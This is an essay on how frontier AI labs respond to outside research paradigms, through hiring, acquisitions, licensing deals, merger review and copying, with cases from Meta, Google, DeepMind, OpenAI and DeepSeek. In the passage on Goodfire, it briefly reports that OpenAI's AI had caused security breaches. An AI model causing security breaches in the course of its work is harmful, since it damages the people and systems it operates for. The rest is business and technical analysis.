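LeCun joined Meta in 2013. He spent five years as founding director of its research group FAIR and seven as chief AI scientist, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*. Meta paid for his research throughout, including V-JEPA 2, a model trained on video that could plan a robot arm's movements.

In April 2025 Meta's LLM Llama 4 had a disappointing reception. Within about three months, Meta created Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, traces the new organisation to a phone call between Wang and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. She puts the bet at more than $100 billion. Meta's chief financial officer warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

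The new organisation concentrated on LLMs. On 19 November 2025, after job cuts in October, LeCun told colleagues that he would leave at the end of the year and start a company, according to Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025). Meta planned to partner with the start-up. LeCun later told the *Financial Times* that the people Meta had hired for its superintelligence effort were completely convinced of LLMs, and that some at Meta would have preferred him to stop calling LLMs a dead end.

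The replacement effect is a poor explanation for Meta's choice. Meta makes its money from advertising and was behind in LLMs, so a new paradigm would have threatened its competitors' AI revenue more than its own. Henderson and Clark's account fits a little better, since FAIR worked separately from the people building Llama. But Meta employed the method's inventor, who could have explained it. The main cause seems to have been a disagreement about what LLMs could do and how soon.

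Meta also had a reasonable case for favouring LLMs. They already had hundreds of millions of users, while LeCun's programme had no comparable product and would take years. Giella reports that Wang said in November 2026 that superintelligence would arrive soon. Someone who believes this would see little value in a slow research programme, even if its ideas were correct, because LLMs would probably reach superintelligence first.

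Nor did Meta abandon the approach. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, nearly all of them working at FAIR, trained JEPA-style world models on 23 robotics datasets covering 12 kinds of robot. The largest has 8 billion parameters, more than any earlier model of its type. They found that its prediction error falls with training compute C according to the formula

L(C) = A × C^(α − γ ln C) + E,

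where E is the error that no amount of compute would remove, and A, α and γ are constants estimated from the experiments. Success at planning in simulation rose with compute too. Only models trained with more than 10^22 operations could solve the simulated tasks that involved handling objects. On a real robot arm, smaller models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped what they were holding.

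A formula like this lets managers estimate what a larger model will do before they pay for it. LLM researchers have had such formulas since 2020, which helped them argue for larger budgets. Zholus and colleagues' world model improved predictably with scale only after they replaced V-JEPA 2, the network that represents the images, with a newer version. A manager who had tested the idea a year earlier might reasonably have concluded that it would never scale.

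### What AMI has shown since

AMI raised its $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. In June it had about a dozen people and no product, according to Tech Times. In September co-founder Michael Rabbat said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. AMI is working with the healthcare company Nabla, whose co-founder Alexandre LeBrun is AMI's chief executive.

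Its clearest research result, *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), came in October. A world model's small errors add up when it plans many steps ahead. To address this, the researchers stacked several JEPA models. The top one makes a rough plan over a long period, and each model below works out how to reach the next point in the plan above it. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to find its way through a maze. A single-level model succeeded 18% of the time. A three-level model succeeded 73% of the time and used less compute for planning.

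The robot's leg positions change quickly and are hard to predict far ahead, so the higher levels learned to ignore them and track its location, as LeCun's theory predicts. Extra levels did not always help, however. A fourth level reduced success in the maze to 63%, and three levels did badly at pushing a block, probably because the training recordings were too short. Zhang and colleagues also used recordings of real robots, but only to compare plans with what had happened. No robot carried out the plans.

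This is good progress for a small company in its first year, and AMI published the code, so any lab can try it. But the progress is far from evidence that JEPA will overtake LLMs. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) overstates AMI's record by treating RoboJEPA as AMI's work, although the RoboJEPA paper credits it to Meta.

### When dismissal is sound judgement

A lab that has bet on LLMs and ignored every proposed replacement has done very well so far. Most changes to the transformer bring no lasting gain, as Narang's and Zhao's teams found, and no alternative paradigm has overtaken LLMs in general ability. In 2026, LLMs also improved sharply in areas where critics had expected them to struggle. GPT-6 Astra's success at controlling robots is especially relevant to LeCun's views because it concerns the physical world.

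LeCun has also made specific predictions that turned out wrong. In a January 2022 interview, he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a far larger successor to GPT-3 would not learn this. Chatbots could answer questions about such situations within about a year. Someone at Meta who remembered that had some reason to discount his later warnings, though a wrong prediction about language doesn't make him wrong about planning.

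Lab leaders disagree on whether LLMs need new ideas. In January 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he still held the view, which he had written down in 2017, that compute, data and a training goal that scales matter much more than clever new techniques. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said that the labs should push scaling as far as they could and that it might be enough, but he suspected that AGI would need one or two more breakthroughs. Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now runs a research start-up, told Patel in November 2025 that the field was moving from an age of scaling back to an age of research.

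These statements also help the speakers' companies raise money, so they are imperfect evidence of what anyone privately believes. LeCun has an interest too. He has called the belief that scaling will bring LLMs to human-level intelligence a "delusion", and in October 2026 he used similar language about Amodei, though in a conversation about AI risk (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). The differences between their views still matter for absorption, because an outsider gets extra time only if every lab capable of responding dismisses the method, and Hassabis, at least, expects something new.

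Large companies can also change course quickly once they are convinced. Google had refused to release its chatbot Meena, but it announced a competitor to ChatGPT in February 2023, just over two months after ChatGPT appeared. By April it had decided to merge its two main AI research groups. Labs adopted reasoning models within months too. In both cases, though, the new product built on LLMs the companies already had, and its success was visible to everyone.

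Nvidia acted on much less evidence. Andrew Ng recalls in *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic’s IPO*, a November 2026 newsletter, that Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, supported his early work on training neural networks with graphics chips. Huang redirected the company towards deep learning long before most people thought it a good idea. But deep learning increased demand for the chips Nvidia already sold, so the change didn't threaten its existing profits. A frontier lab would be in a similar position if a new paradigm needed a lot of compute, but it would have much more to lose if the paradigm needed hardly any.

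### Telling prejudice from a low estimate

A lab's low estimate of a new method's chances isn't prejudice if the lab revises it when evidence arrives. Suppose a lab gives a method a 1% chance of being a real advance, and the method then passes a test that real advances pass 16 times as often as false ones, as in the earlier screening example. The lab's estimate should rise to about 14%, and it could still sensibly decline to move its main cluster. A second independent success should raise the estimate to about 72%. A lab still at 1% after both successes would be ignoring the evidence.

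Outsiders can see some of a lab's spending, but not its estimate of whether a new method will work. A 1% chance of a method worth $10 billion has an expected value of $100 million, which justifies a $10 million experiment and a few specialists, but not a reorganisation of the company. So a lab with a well-founded low estimate should usually have a small research programme. If it has no programme and can't say what result would make it start one, prejudice is a more likely explanation than a well-founded estimate.

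A lab may also reject a new method because it tested the method on the wrong task. A world model for robots will fail a test of programming ability, so a manager who demands that it beat an LLM there will reject it however useful it is for robotics. LeCun's supporters can also judge unfairly, by counting every failure of an LLM in the physical world and dismissing its successes as tricks. The fairest tests are those that both sides accept in advance, such as teaching a robot an unfamiliar task with a fixed amount of practice.

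A lab could check its record of judging outside ideas over several years. If it had given 100 ideas a 2% chance of success each, about two should have succeeded elsewhere. Ten successes would mean its staff were far too pessimistic, even if each rejection had looked sensible. No frontier lab appears to publish such a record, and there would be too few true paradigm changes to learn much from.

By these standards, Meta's decision looks more like a low estimate of JEPA's promise than a prejudice against it. Meta kept a team on JEPA after LeCun left and let that team train the largest model of its kind. Meta can now test its judgement against the scaling formula, which predicts how much a larger model should improve. If the next models improve as predicted and Meta still won't pay for bigger ones, its low estimate will be harder to defend. Meta may also have fewer people able to make the case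 for bigger models. Mahmoud Assran, one of RoboJEPA's three senior authors, has since joined AMI, according to French Tech Journal.

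## Hiring, buying and investing in promising groups

If a lab wants an outsider's method but can't simply copy it, the lab can hire some of the researchers, buy the company, license its technology while hiring its staff, or take a minority stake.

### What each kind of deal gives a lab

Hiring one researcher takes the least paperwork. In California, where courts refuse to enforce most agreements not to join a competitor, the move can take only a few weeks. British employers can hold senior staff to long notice periods and to reasonable bans on working for a competitor afterwards, so a lab might wait six months or more for a scientist from a London start-up. The lab gains the researcher's skill and judgement, including a sense of which approaches tend to fail, but not the old employer's code, patents or trained models, and the researcher isn't allowed to share its trade secrets. If the important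 knowledge is spread across a team, hiring one person may not be enough.

Buying a whole company includes all its property. The buyer signs a confidentiality agreement, inspects the company's contracts and technology, agrees a price and, if the deal is large enough, waits for competition authorities to approve it. A small purchase can close in a month or two, while a contested one can take more than a year. Staff can still resign after the sale, so buyers usually pay key employees part of the money over several years, on condition that they stay.

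Since 2024 large technology companies have often licensed a start-up's technology and hired its founders and best researchers instead of buying the company. The start-up stays a separate company and can use the licence fee to pay off its investors. Such deals can be very quick. Google announced one with Windsurf, which makes coding tools, on the day in July 2025 that OpenAI's exclusive right to negotiate a $3 billion purchase of Windsurf ran out. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of his staff and licensed the technology, for about $2.4 billion. Bloomberg's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026) reports a smaller deal, in which Google DeepMind agreed to pay Contextual AI roughly $100 million and got a licence and more than 20 researchers, including the chief executive, Douwe Kiela. That is at most about $5 million per researcher, even if the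 licence was worth nothing.

A minority stake takes a few weeks to arrange if the start-up is already raising money. The lab gets shares and any other rights in the contract, but the start-up keeps its method. A lab in a hurry would therefore probably license the method and hire the people who built it.

### How soon Google bought three earlier groups

In autumn 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with a deep neural network. Their error rate was about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. They then set up DNNresearch, a company with three people and no product, and auctioned it that December. The journalist Cade Metz describes the auction in *Genius Makers* (2021). Google, Microsoft, the Chinese company Baidu and DeepMind, then a small London start-up, all bid. Hinton stopped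 the bidding at $44 million and sold to Google because he preferred to work there.

In December 2013 DeepMind published a system that learned to play Atari games from the images on the screen, and in January 2014 Google agreed to buy the company. Press reports put the price between $400 million and $650 million. Facebook had also wanted to buy it. DeepMind's founders had enough bargaining power to set conditions, including an ethics board for the technology.

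Vicarious, an American start-up that took ideas from the brain, went much longer before it was bought. It gained worldwide attention in 2013 for software that could read CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots, according to the World Economic Forum's *Dileep George*, a profile of its co-founder. It raised $250 million from investors including Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Intrinsic, a robotics company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, then bought it, according to The Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's Intrinsic acquires robotic software firm Vicarious for undisclosed sum* (2022).

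| Group | Key result | Deal announced | Time between | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNNresearch | ImageNet win, autumn 2012 | March 2013 | about 5 months | $44 million |
| DeepMind | Atari system, December 2013 | January 2014 | about 1 month | $400–650 million (press reports) |
| Vicarious | CAPTCHA software, 2013 | April 2022 | more than 8 years | undisclosed |

Google's purchase of DNNresearch is the best historical case for the view that labs would absorb a new paradigm. Deep learning replaced earlier methods of image recognition, and within half a year Google had hired the academics who invented it. But Hinton's team had already described the network in a paper, so Google was paying for the three people who were best at building such networks, not for a secret. Microsoft and Baidu adopted deep learning even though they lost the auction.

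The one-month gap for DeepMind is misleading because Google was already interested before the Atari paper appeared. Ordinary deep learning overtook most of what Vicarious had been trying to do, and Alphabet seems to have lost little by waiting, so the eight-year gap for Vicarious doesn't show that Alphabet was slow. The table also leaves out groups that refused to sell, so we can't use it to estimate how often labs succeed in buying the groups they want.

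Alphabet split Vicarious up. The chief executive, Scott Phoenix, went to Intrinsic with engineers, roboticists and business staff, while the chief technology officer, Dileep George, joined DeepMind with a smaller team. George stayed for less than four years. In February 2026 he became head of AI at Astera, a non-profit research organisation (McCaleb, 2026, *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*). Astera's *Dileep George* lists him as head of AI research. Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla, a long-standing colleague, also left DeepMind for Astera, where he will work on world models for long-range planning.

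At Astera, George will work with the neuroscientist Doris Tsao, whose group studies how the brain produces perception and thought. Her findings are meant to suggest designs for AI systems, and problems with those systems to suggest new experiments on the brain. McCaleb, who co-founded Astera, promises the effort more than $1 billion over ten years. The programme is about as close as any funded one comes to the brain-like AI that Byrnes worries about. Alphabet used to employ its leader, but he left. A lab could not buy Astera like a start-up, because a non-profit has no shares to sell. But Astera says it is committed to open science, so a lab may be able to read the results for free.

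### Noam Shazeer's two departures from Google

Noam Shazeer's career shows what a lab can lose by turning down a project and how much it may pay to get the people back. Huxiu's *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026) traces his career from 2000, when he joined Google as an early engineer. He left in 2009 and returned in 2012. In 2017 he was one of eight authors of the paper that introduced the transformer. He also did early work on "mixture of experts" models, which save computation by using only part of the network for each input.

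Shazeer and his colleague Daniel De Freitas then worked on the chatbot Meena. In an internal memo, "Meena Eats the World", Shazeer predicted that chatbots could replace Google's search engine and bring in trillions of dollars. Google's executives would not release Meena, citing concerns about safety and fairness. In 2021 the two men left and founded Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters and imitations of celebrities. By March 2023 it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1 billion.

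In August 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to bring back Shazeer, De Freitas and some of their researchers. It received non-exclusive rights to Character.AI's technology, and Character.AI remained a separate company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal*. Shazeer became one of the leaders of Google's Gemini models, but on 17 June 2026 he said he was leaving for OpenAI (Dey and Cai, 2026, *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI*). *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI* (Chang, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that Shazeer would lead research on model architecture, and that Sam Altman said he had waited ten years to work with him.

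Google's own staff built Meena, and one of them wrote a memo about what it might become, so ignorance can't explain why Google missed its importance. Its executives thought the product wasn't ready or the risks were high, and changed course only after ChatGPT came out. Google brought Shazeer back about three years after he left. The deal was still good value in one respect, since Dey and Cai note that he has been credited as a key figure in helping Gemini catch up with ChatGPT, and his colleagues presumably keep most of what they learned from him.

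Shazeer's value lies partly in knowledge that no licence covers. In a podcast interview that Huxiu summarises, he said a researcher can think of a small experiment in the morning and run it the same day. But at the largest scale a lab gets only one full run, improvements that worked separately may not work together, and experts have to work out afterwards which changes helped. Someone who has done this several times could save a lab months in scaling up a new method, even one invented elsewhere.

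Google lost him when he moved to OpenAI, but a frontier lab still employs him, so it also matters whether the question is about one lab or all of them. Outsiders gain only if experienced people leave the frontier labs altogether, as many have.

### The companies that former lab researchers have founded

David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence has recruited heavily from Google DeepMind. According to Kahn, three of the six cofounders it confirmed in September 2026 had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 system for the strategy game StarCraft II. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, will run reinforcement learning. A fourth cofounder, also from DeepMind, helped build Google's MetNet weather-prediction models. The company raised its money in April 2026, three months after Silver became a director.

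Emulate's three founders, Jack Parker-Holder, Matthew McGill and Philip Ball, all worked on DeepMind's world models. They started the company in August 2026. By 17 September they were reportedly in advanced talks to raise up to $700 million (Dina, 2026, *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*). The *Financial Times* and Bloomberg gave different valuations, and the terms could still change.

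Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, had been at the company since 1999 and co-founded its Google Brain research team. He left in August 2026 with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to start Discovery Loop, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean’s AI startup Discovery Loop raises US$1.2 billion* (2026). They want AI agents to run experiments and use the results to improve Discovery Loop's own models and software. In *Our Seed Round* (2026), Dean says the agents had completed more than 5,000 such loops by 2 December, and that each of the 43 staff is at least ten times as productive as people elsewhere by "various metrics", which he doesn't specify.

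Richard Sutton's Oak Lab has made the most radical proposal of these companies. Sutton and Khurram Javed left Keen Technologies, a start-up run by the programmer John Carmack, in July 2026. They want their continually learning agent to run on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. Sutton has called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they need "fundamentally new ideas" (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*).

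Universities still produce founders. Stanford professors Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin started Noeri, whose software studies how a company works and changes the instructions, tools and sometimes models it uses for each task. A person approves every change. Dina (2026), in *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*, reports that Noeri's systems can work with other companies' models, so a frontier lab could be both its supplier and its competitor.

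| Company | Where the founders came from | Method | Money | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence | Mostly Google DeepMind | Reinforcement learning | $1.1 billion, closed April 2026 | about $5 billion |
| Discovery Loop | Google | Agents that run experiments and improve AI systems | $1.2 billion, closed by December 2026 | not stated |
| Emulate | Google DeepMind | World models | up to $700 million, in talks in September 2026 | $3 billion or $3.7 billion before new money |
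| Oak Lab | Keen Technologies | Continual learning from experience | not known | not known |
| Noeri | Stanford University | Systems that adapt tools and models to a task | $110 million, closed November 2026 | undisclosed |

None of these five appears to have been bought as of early December 2026. LeCun's AMI is also still independent, but World Labs is joining AMD.

Departures on this scale remove people who could have judged or scaled up an outside method, although Google may still know how its former researchers think. For example, a lab whose world-model specialists leave for Emulate can't ask them to evaluate Emulate's work.

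Some methods would be harder to absorb than others. Discovery Loop and Noeri are working on things the frontier labs already do in some form, so a lab could probably build its own version if either company found a better way. Ineffable would be harder to match, and Oak Lab harder still, because its founders want to rework the learning method itself.

Large early rounds also make a start-up harder to buy. Dina puts Ineffable's valuation at about $5.1 billion. If that includes the $1.1 billion it raised, the new investors own about 22% of the company. They couldn't outvote Silver and his colleagues on a sale unless their shares carried extra votes or they had negotiated special rights. They would also want well over $5.1 billion, since they would only get their money back at that price. For comparison, Google paid $2.7 billion for the whole Character.AI deal.

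### Alphabet's stake in Discovery Loop

Alphabet was among the investors in Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion round. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had already told staff in August that Alphabet would be a founding investor and cloud partner. Pichai and Hassabis also say in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Google and the start-up will collaborate on "a research framework for ML systems" and related infrastructure. Neither this announcement nor Dean's mentions a board seat, voting rights or a licence to whatever Discovery Loop invents.

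A share on its own gives its owner a claim on future profits and usually a vote, but no right to use the company's inventions. Investors in start-ups normally negotiate further rights by contract. Larger investors often receive regular accounts and budgets, and the right to buy enough shares in later rounds to keep their percentage. The lead investors, here Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures, are the most likely to have board seats. A corporate investor sometimes asks for notice of any takeover offer, or for the right to match it. Such a right would be the most useful one for Alphabet, because no other lab could then buy Discovery Loop before Alphabet had a chance to respond. But founders tend to resist it because it deters other bidders.

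A stake in an AI lab can carry few rights. Court filings that became public in early 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no vote, no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings. Other investors have received more rights. A staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), examined investments by Microsoft, Amazon and Google in OpenAI and Anthropic. It found that some of the contracts gave the cloud companies rights to be consulted, a measure of control or exclusivity, and that a partner could gain access to sensitive technical information.

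Alphabet may learn more from the joint research than from its shares. Engineers building a framework together discuss its purpose, so Alphabet's could learn which kinds of experiment Discovery Loop wants to run. But Dean knows Google at least as well as Google knows Discovery Loop, and he can decide what to keep to himself. The stake probably gives Alphabet an early warning and a friendly hearing if it ever wants to buy the company, but it doesn't give Alphabet the method unless there are unannounced terms.

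### Why an idea is hard to sell

Suppose Discovery Loop, or a lone academic, wanted to sell a new learning method. In the 1962 paper that introduced the replacement effect, Kenneth Arrow also described a problem with selling information. A buyer can't tell what an idea is worth until the seller explains it, and by then the buyer has the idea and no longer needs to pay.

A patent that covered the method well would solve this, but patents on mathematical techniques are hard to get, and it is hard to prove that a competitor is using a patented technique inside a data centre. Confidentiality agreements help a little, but many large companies dislike signing them because the seller may later sue if the company's own researchers are working on something similar.

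The seller can instead demonstrate results, for example by offering to train a system on a task the lab chooses, using an agreed number of chips, and letting the lab test it without seeing the code. This works well for a method that already beats an LLM at something. It is of little use for the kind of method Byrnes describes, which has nothing impressive to show until late, because the seller would have to explain the theory to interest anyone.

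Competition between buyers can protect a seller who has already revealed the idea. James Anton and Dennis Yao worked this out in *Expropriation and Inventions* (1994). Suppose a method is worth $10 billion to a lab that has it alone, but only $4 billion to each of two labs if both have it. An inventor shows it to the first lab, which could now use it without paying. But the inventor can still go to the second lab, which would cost the first one

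$10 billion − $4 billion = $6 billion.

The first lab should therefore pay up to $6 billion for the inventor to work only with it. The threat is weaker if the first lab thinks its competitor will soon discover the method anyway, and disappears once the inventor publishes.

Hiring avoids much of the paradox, which may be one reason labs do so much of it. The bidders for DNNresearch already knew the method and were bidding for people who would keep having ideas. An academic who publishes first and then takes a job can be paid well without selling the idea, but this works only for people willing to be hired.

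### Founders who refuse

In 2025 Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, the research start-up Ilya Sutskever had founded after leaving OpenAI. Sutskever, who had earlier sold DNNresearch with Hinton, refused, and Meta then hired the start-up's chief executive, Daniel Gross. Thinking Machines, another research start-up, similarly lost two co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, who went back to OpenAI in January 2026. A founder who refuses to sell can't stop colleagues from accepting jobs, and if several people understand the method, the lab may need only one or two of them.

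Some founders refuse to sell because they have more confidence in their method than the lab does. Suppose a working version would be worth $100 billion. The founders think they have a 10% chance of succeeding, so they value the company at $10 billion. A lab that thinks the chance is 2% will offer at most $2 billion, so the two can't agree on a price. A good result would bring their estimates closer. If both came to think the chance was 50%, they could agree on a price near $50 billion, but by then the outsider would have used part of its lead time to make progress, and some labs might be unable to pay.

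The founders may also care about things other than money. DeepMind's founders wanted an ethics board. Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' profit, which gives them firmer grounds to turn down the highest bid. Anyone who left a lab because its managers would not support a project has a reason not to go back.

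Rival bids can delay a deal or send the group somewhere else, but they don't necessarily help outsiders. If Google and OpenAI compete for a start-up, one of them will probably get it. A lab can even bid for a start-up that a rival has backed. OpenAI explored paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, an Anthropic-backed start-up that studies why AI models behave as they do, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches, and its leaders spoke to Goodfire several times that summer. Goodfire makes tools for studying existing models, not a new paradigm, but the talks show how fast a lab's interest can grow once it has an urgent problem.

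### Merger control

In the United States, companies must report most purchases above a threshold ($133.9 million in 2026) to the FTC and the Justice Department, then wait 30 days before completing them. If officials ask for more information, the review can last many months. Companies don't have to report smaller deals in advance, but officials can still challenge them. An investor also doesn't have to report buying up to 10% of a company's voting shares if it doesn't intend to influence the company.

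The roughly $100 million Contextual AI deal would fall below the threshold even if it counted as a purchase, and a non-exclusive licence combined with job offers often doesn't. By May 2025, according to press reports, the Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured the Character.AI deal to avoid a merger review. Shazeer left Google 13 months later, so the earlier situation would have been hard to restore even if a challenge had succeeded.

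British law defines mergers more broadly. In March 2024 Microsoft agreed to pay about $650 million to license the technology of Inflection, a chatbot company, and hired most of its staff. The Competition and Markets Authority decided that taking on a team together with its know-how could amount to a merger, but cleared the deal in September 2024 because Inflection had been a weak competitor. Since January 2025 the authority has also been able to examine purchases by a company with at least a third of a British market and £350 million of British sales. The target must have some link to Britain, but it can sell almost nothing. Ineffable and Emulate are both based in Britain. A full review takes 40 working days for the first stage and at least 24 weeks for the second.

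The European Union's power to review a merger depends mainly on the companies' sales, and a research start-up usually has none. For some years the European Commission invited national authorities to refer small deals to it. In September 2024 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina, that a national authority can't refer a deal that it has no power to review itself. Seven countries that had asked the Commission to look at Microsoft's deal with Inflection then withdrew their requests. Several countries, including Italy and Denmark, have since used or acquired powers to call in smaller deals, so some of these deals can still be reviewed.

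These rules would slow a frontier lab most if it tried to buy a well-known start-up outright for several billion dollars, and hardly at all if it hired ten people. Even when an authority objects to a deal that combines a licence with hiring, the researchers have often already moved. If the authority then orders the companies to separate, the lab's staff will still know what the researchers have told them.

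Other governments can also intervene. China was forcing Meta to unwind a $2 billion deal in June 2026, according to The Information's *Why Google Star AI Researcher Joined OpenAI, New OpenClaw Competitor* (2026). An American lab that tried to buy a Chinese group with a promising method should probably expect the same.

### Could a lab buy a method in order to bury it?

A lab may want to keep others from using a new method even if it doesn't want to use the method itself. This worry comes from the drug industry. In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), the economists Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma followed more than 16,000 drug projects to see what happened after another company bought the developer. They called a project overlapping if the buyer already had a drug that treated the same kind of illness in the same way.

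In a typical year, 17.5% of the purchased projects that didn't overlap took a further step in development, compared with 13.4% of those that did, a rate 23.4% lower. The difference was larger when the buyer faced little competition or had many years left on its patent, and so had the most to lose from a new drug.

Cunningham and colleagues used these figures to estimate how many purchases were made to stop a project. Suppose that a share k of overlapping purchases are of this kind and that development always stops after them, while the rest continue at the normal rate. Then

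17.5% × (1 − k) = 13.4%, so k ≈ 23.4%.

A little under a quarter of all purchases overlapped, so this comes to about 5.3% of the total, or 7.4% under other assumptions. These purchases were also unusually common just below the price at which American companies have to report a deal.

A project dropped because it was failing could look the same in the data as one the buyer shut down deliberately, so Cunningham and colleagues tested several other explanations. One was that the buyers wanted the scientists, but only about 22% of the inventors went to work for the buyer, and those who did were no more productive afterwards. The evidence that some buyers deliberately shut projects down is good, though more than nine in ten purchases had some other purpose.

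A frontier lab would have the strongest motive to suppress a method that made its data centres less valuable, but this would be much harder than it is for a drug company to suppress a drug. A drug patent covers a particular molecule, and its owner can stop others from selling that molecule for years. A lab that buys an AI start-up gets its code and perhaps some patents, but the researchers can leave and try a related approach. If they have already published the method, the lab can no longer suppress it. A non-exclusive licence, such as the one Google got from Character.AI, doesn't stop the start-up from licensing the same technology to others. A lab that shelved a promising method would also have to worry that a competitor was already developing it.

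Secrecy could make it easier for a lab to bury a method. If only three people knew of it, the lab could hire all three, pay them well to stay and give them other work. Nobody outside the lab would know the method existed. This might delay it by several years, until one of them left or someone else found it.

A lab could also stop an acquired group's work unintentionally. Google brought back the founders of Character.AI and put one of them, Noam Shazeer, to work on Gemini, which was a sensible use of his time. A lab that bought a brain-inspired start-up during a close race in LLMs would be tempted to move its researchers to LLMs too, and the original project might stop because nobody had time for it. The researchers would still know how to continue the project, and some might leave to do that, as Dileep George has.

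## Copying a method, and how far secrecy slows it

A lab that can't hire an outsider or buy their company has to reproduce the method on its own. How long this takes depends on how much the inventor has published, how much compute a working version needs, and how much related work the lab has already done. Google published nearly everything about the transformer, while OpenAI kept most of the details of its first reasoning model secret. Comparing the two cases gives a rough idea of how much secrecy slows copying.

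### The transformer

Google researchers posted the transformer paper on 12 June 2017 and released code within days, so competitors did not have to rediscover any of the network's design. The larger of the two translation models took three and a half days to train on eight graphics chips, so a well-equipped university group could repeat the work.

OpenAI was then a non-profit that had spent about $8 million on cloud computing in 2017. In June 2018 it released GPT, a transformer with 117 million parameters. OpenAI first trained GPT to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books, which took a month on eight chips, and then trained it briefly for each task. OpenAI's contribution was a new use for the transformer, and even that combined published ideas, since Google researchers had pre-trained an older kind of network on unlabelled text in 2015.

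Google released its BERT model, which learned by filling in missing words, in October 2018, within four months of GPT. It made one version the same size as GPT to allow a direct comparison. A year later, Google was using BERT to help interpret searches. If GPT was the outsider's first important result, Google took it seriously and quickly produced its own version.

OpenAI still exploited the approach first. It built GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, in 2020, and released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By then Google had copied the method and scaled it up to train PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, but it had not decided to sell the result and had declined to release its chatbot Meena. Google did use the transformer to improve search and later to build Gemini, but OpenAI gained a leading position in a new market. ChatGPT came almost five and a half years after Google's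 paper, so the transformer is a poor example of a sudden leap.

GPT-2 was also a small test of secrecy. OpenAI described the model in a paper but at first withheld the largest version because it feared misuse. Six months later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two young researchers from Brown University, released their own version, which had used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. GPT-3's scale delayed copies for longer than secrecy had delayed the copy of GPT-2. OpenAI had described GPT-3 at length, but the Israeli company AI21 released a model of similar size only after about 15 months, and Meta did so after two years. Meta's published log of its training run records at least 35 manual restarts because of hardware failures over about two months.

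### Reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The company said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to work through problems in a long chain of thought. Its graphs showed that accuracy on competition mathematics rose with more training and with more time to think. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the training problems or how it scored answers. It also hid the full chain of thought from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

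Competitors therefore knew what kind of training OpenAI had used and that it worked, but they had to work out their own version. Many guessed that OpenAI scored each step of an answer, as its researchers had done in a 2023 paper, or searched through possible continuations as AlphaGo searched through moves. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried both and reported that it couldn't make either work well at scale.

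What did work was simpler. DeepSeek's R1-Zero model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and a program gave each answer a reward r, mainly for being correct. The training algorithm then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation.

Training made answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. With this method, which doesn't require anyone to rate the reasoning, the model's accuracy on a difficult American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. For the finished R1 model, DeepSeek added examples of readable solutions and more rounds of training.

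DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, with its weights (the trained parameters) and a paper describing the method. Other companies had also been quick:

| Company | Reasoning model | Released | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | 28 November 2024 | 77 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
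| DeepSeek | R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 165 |

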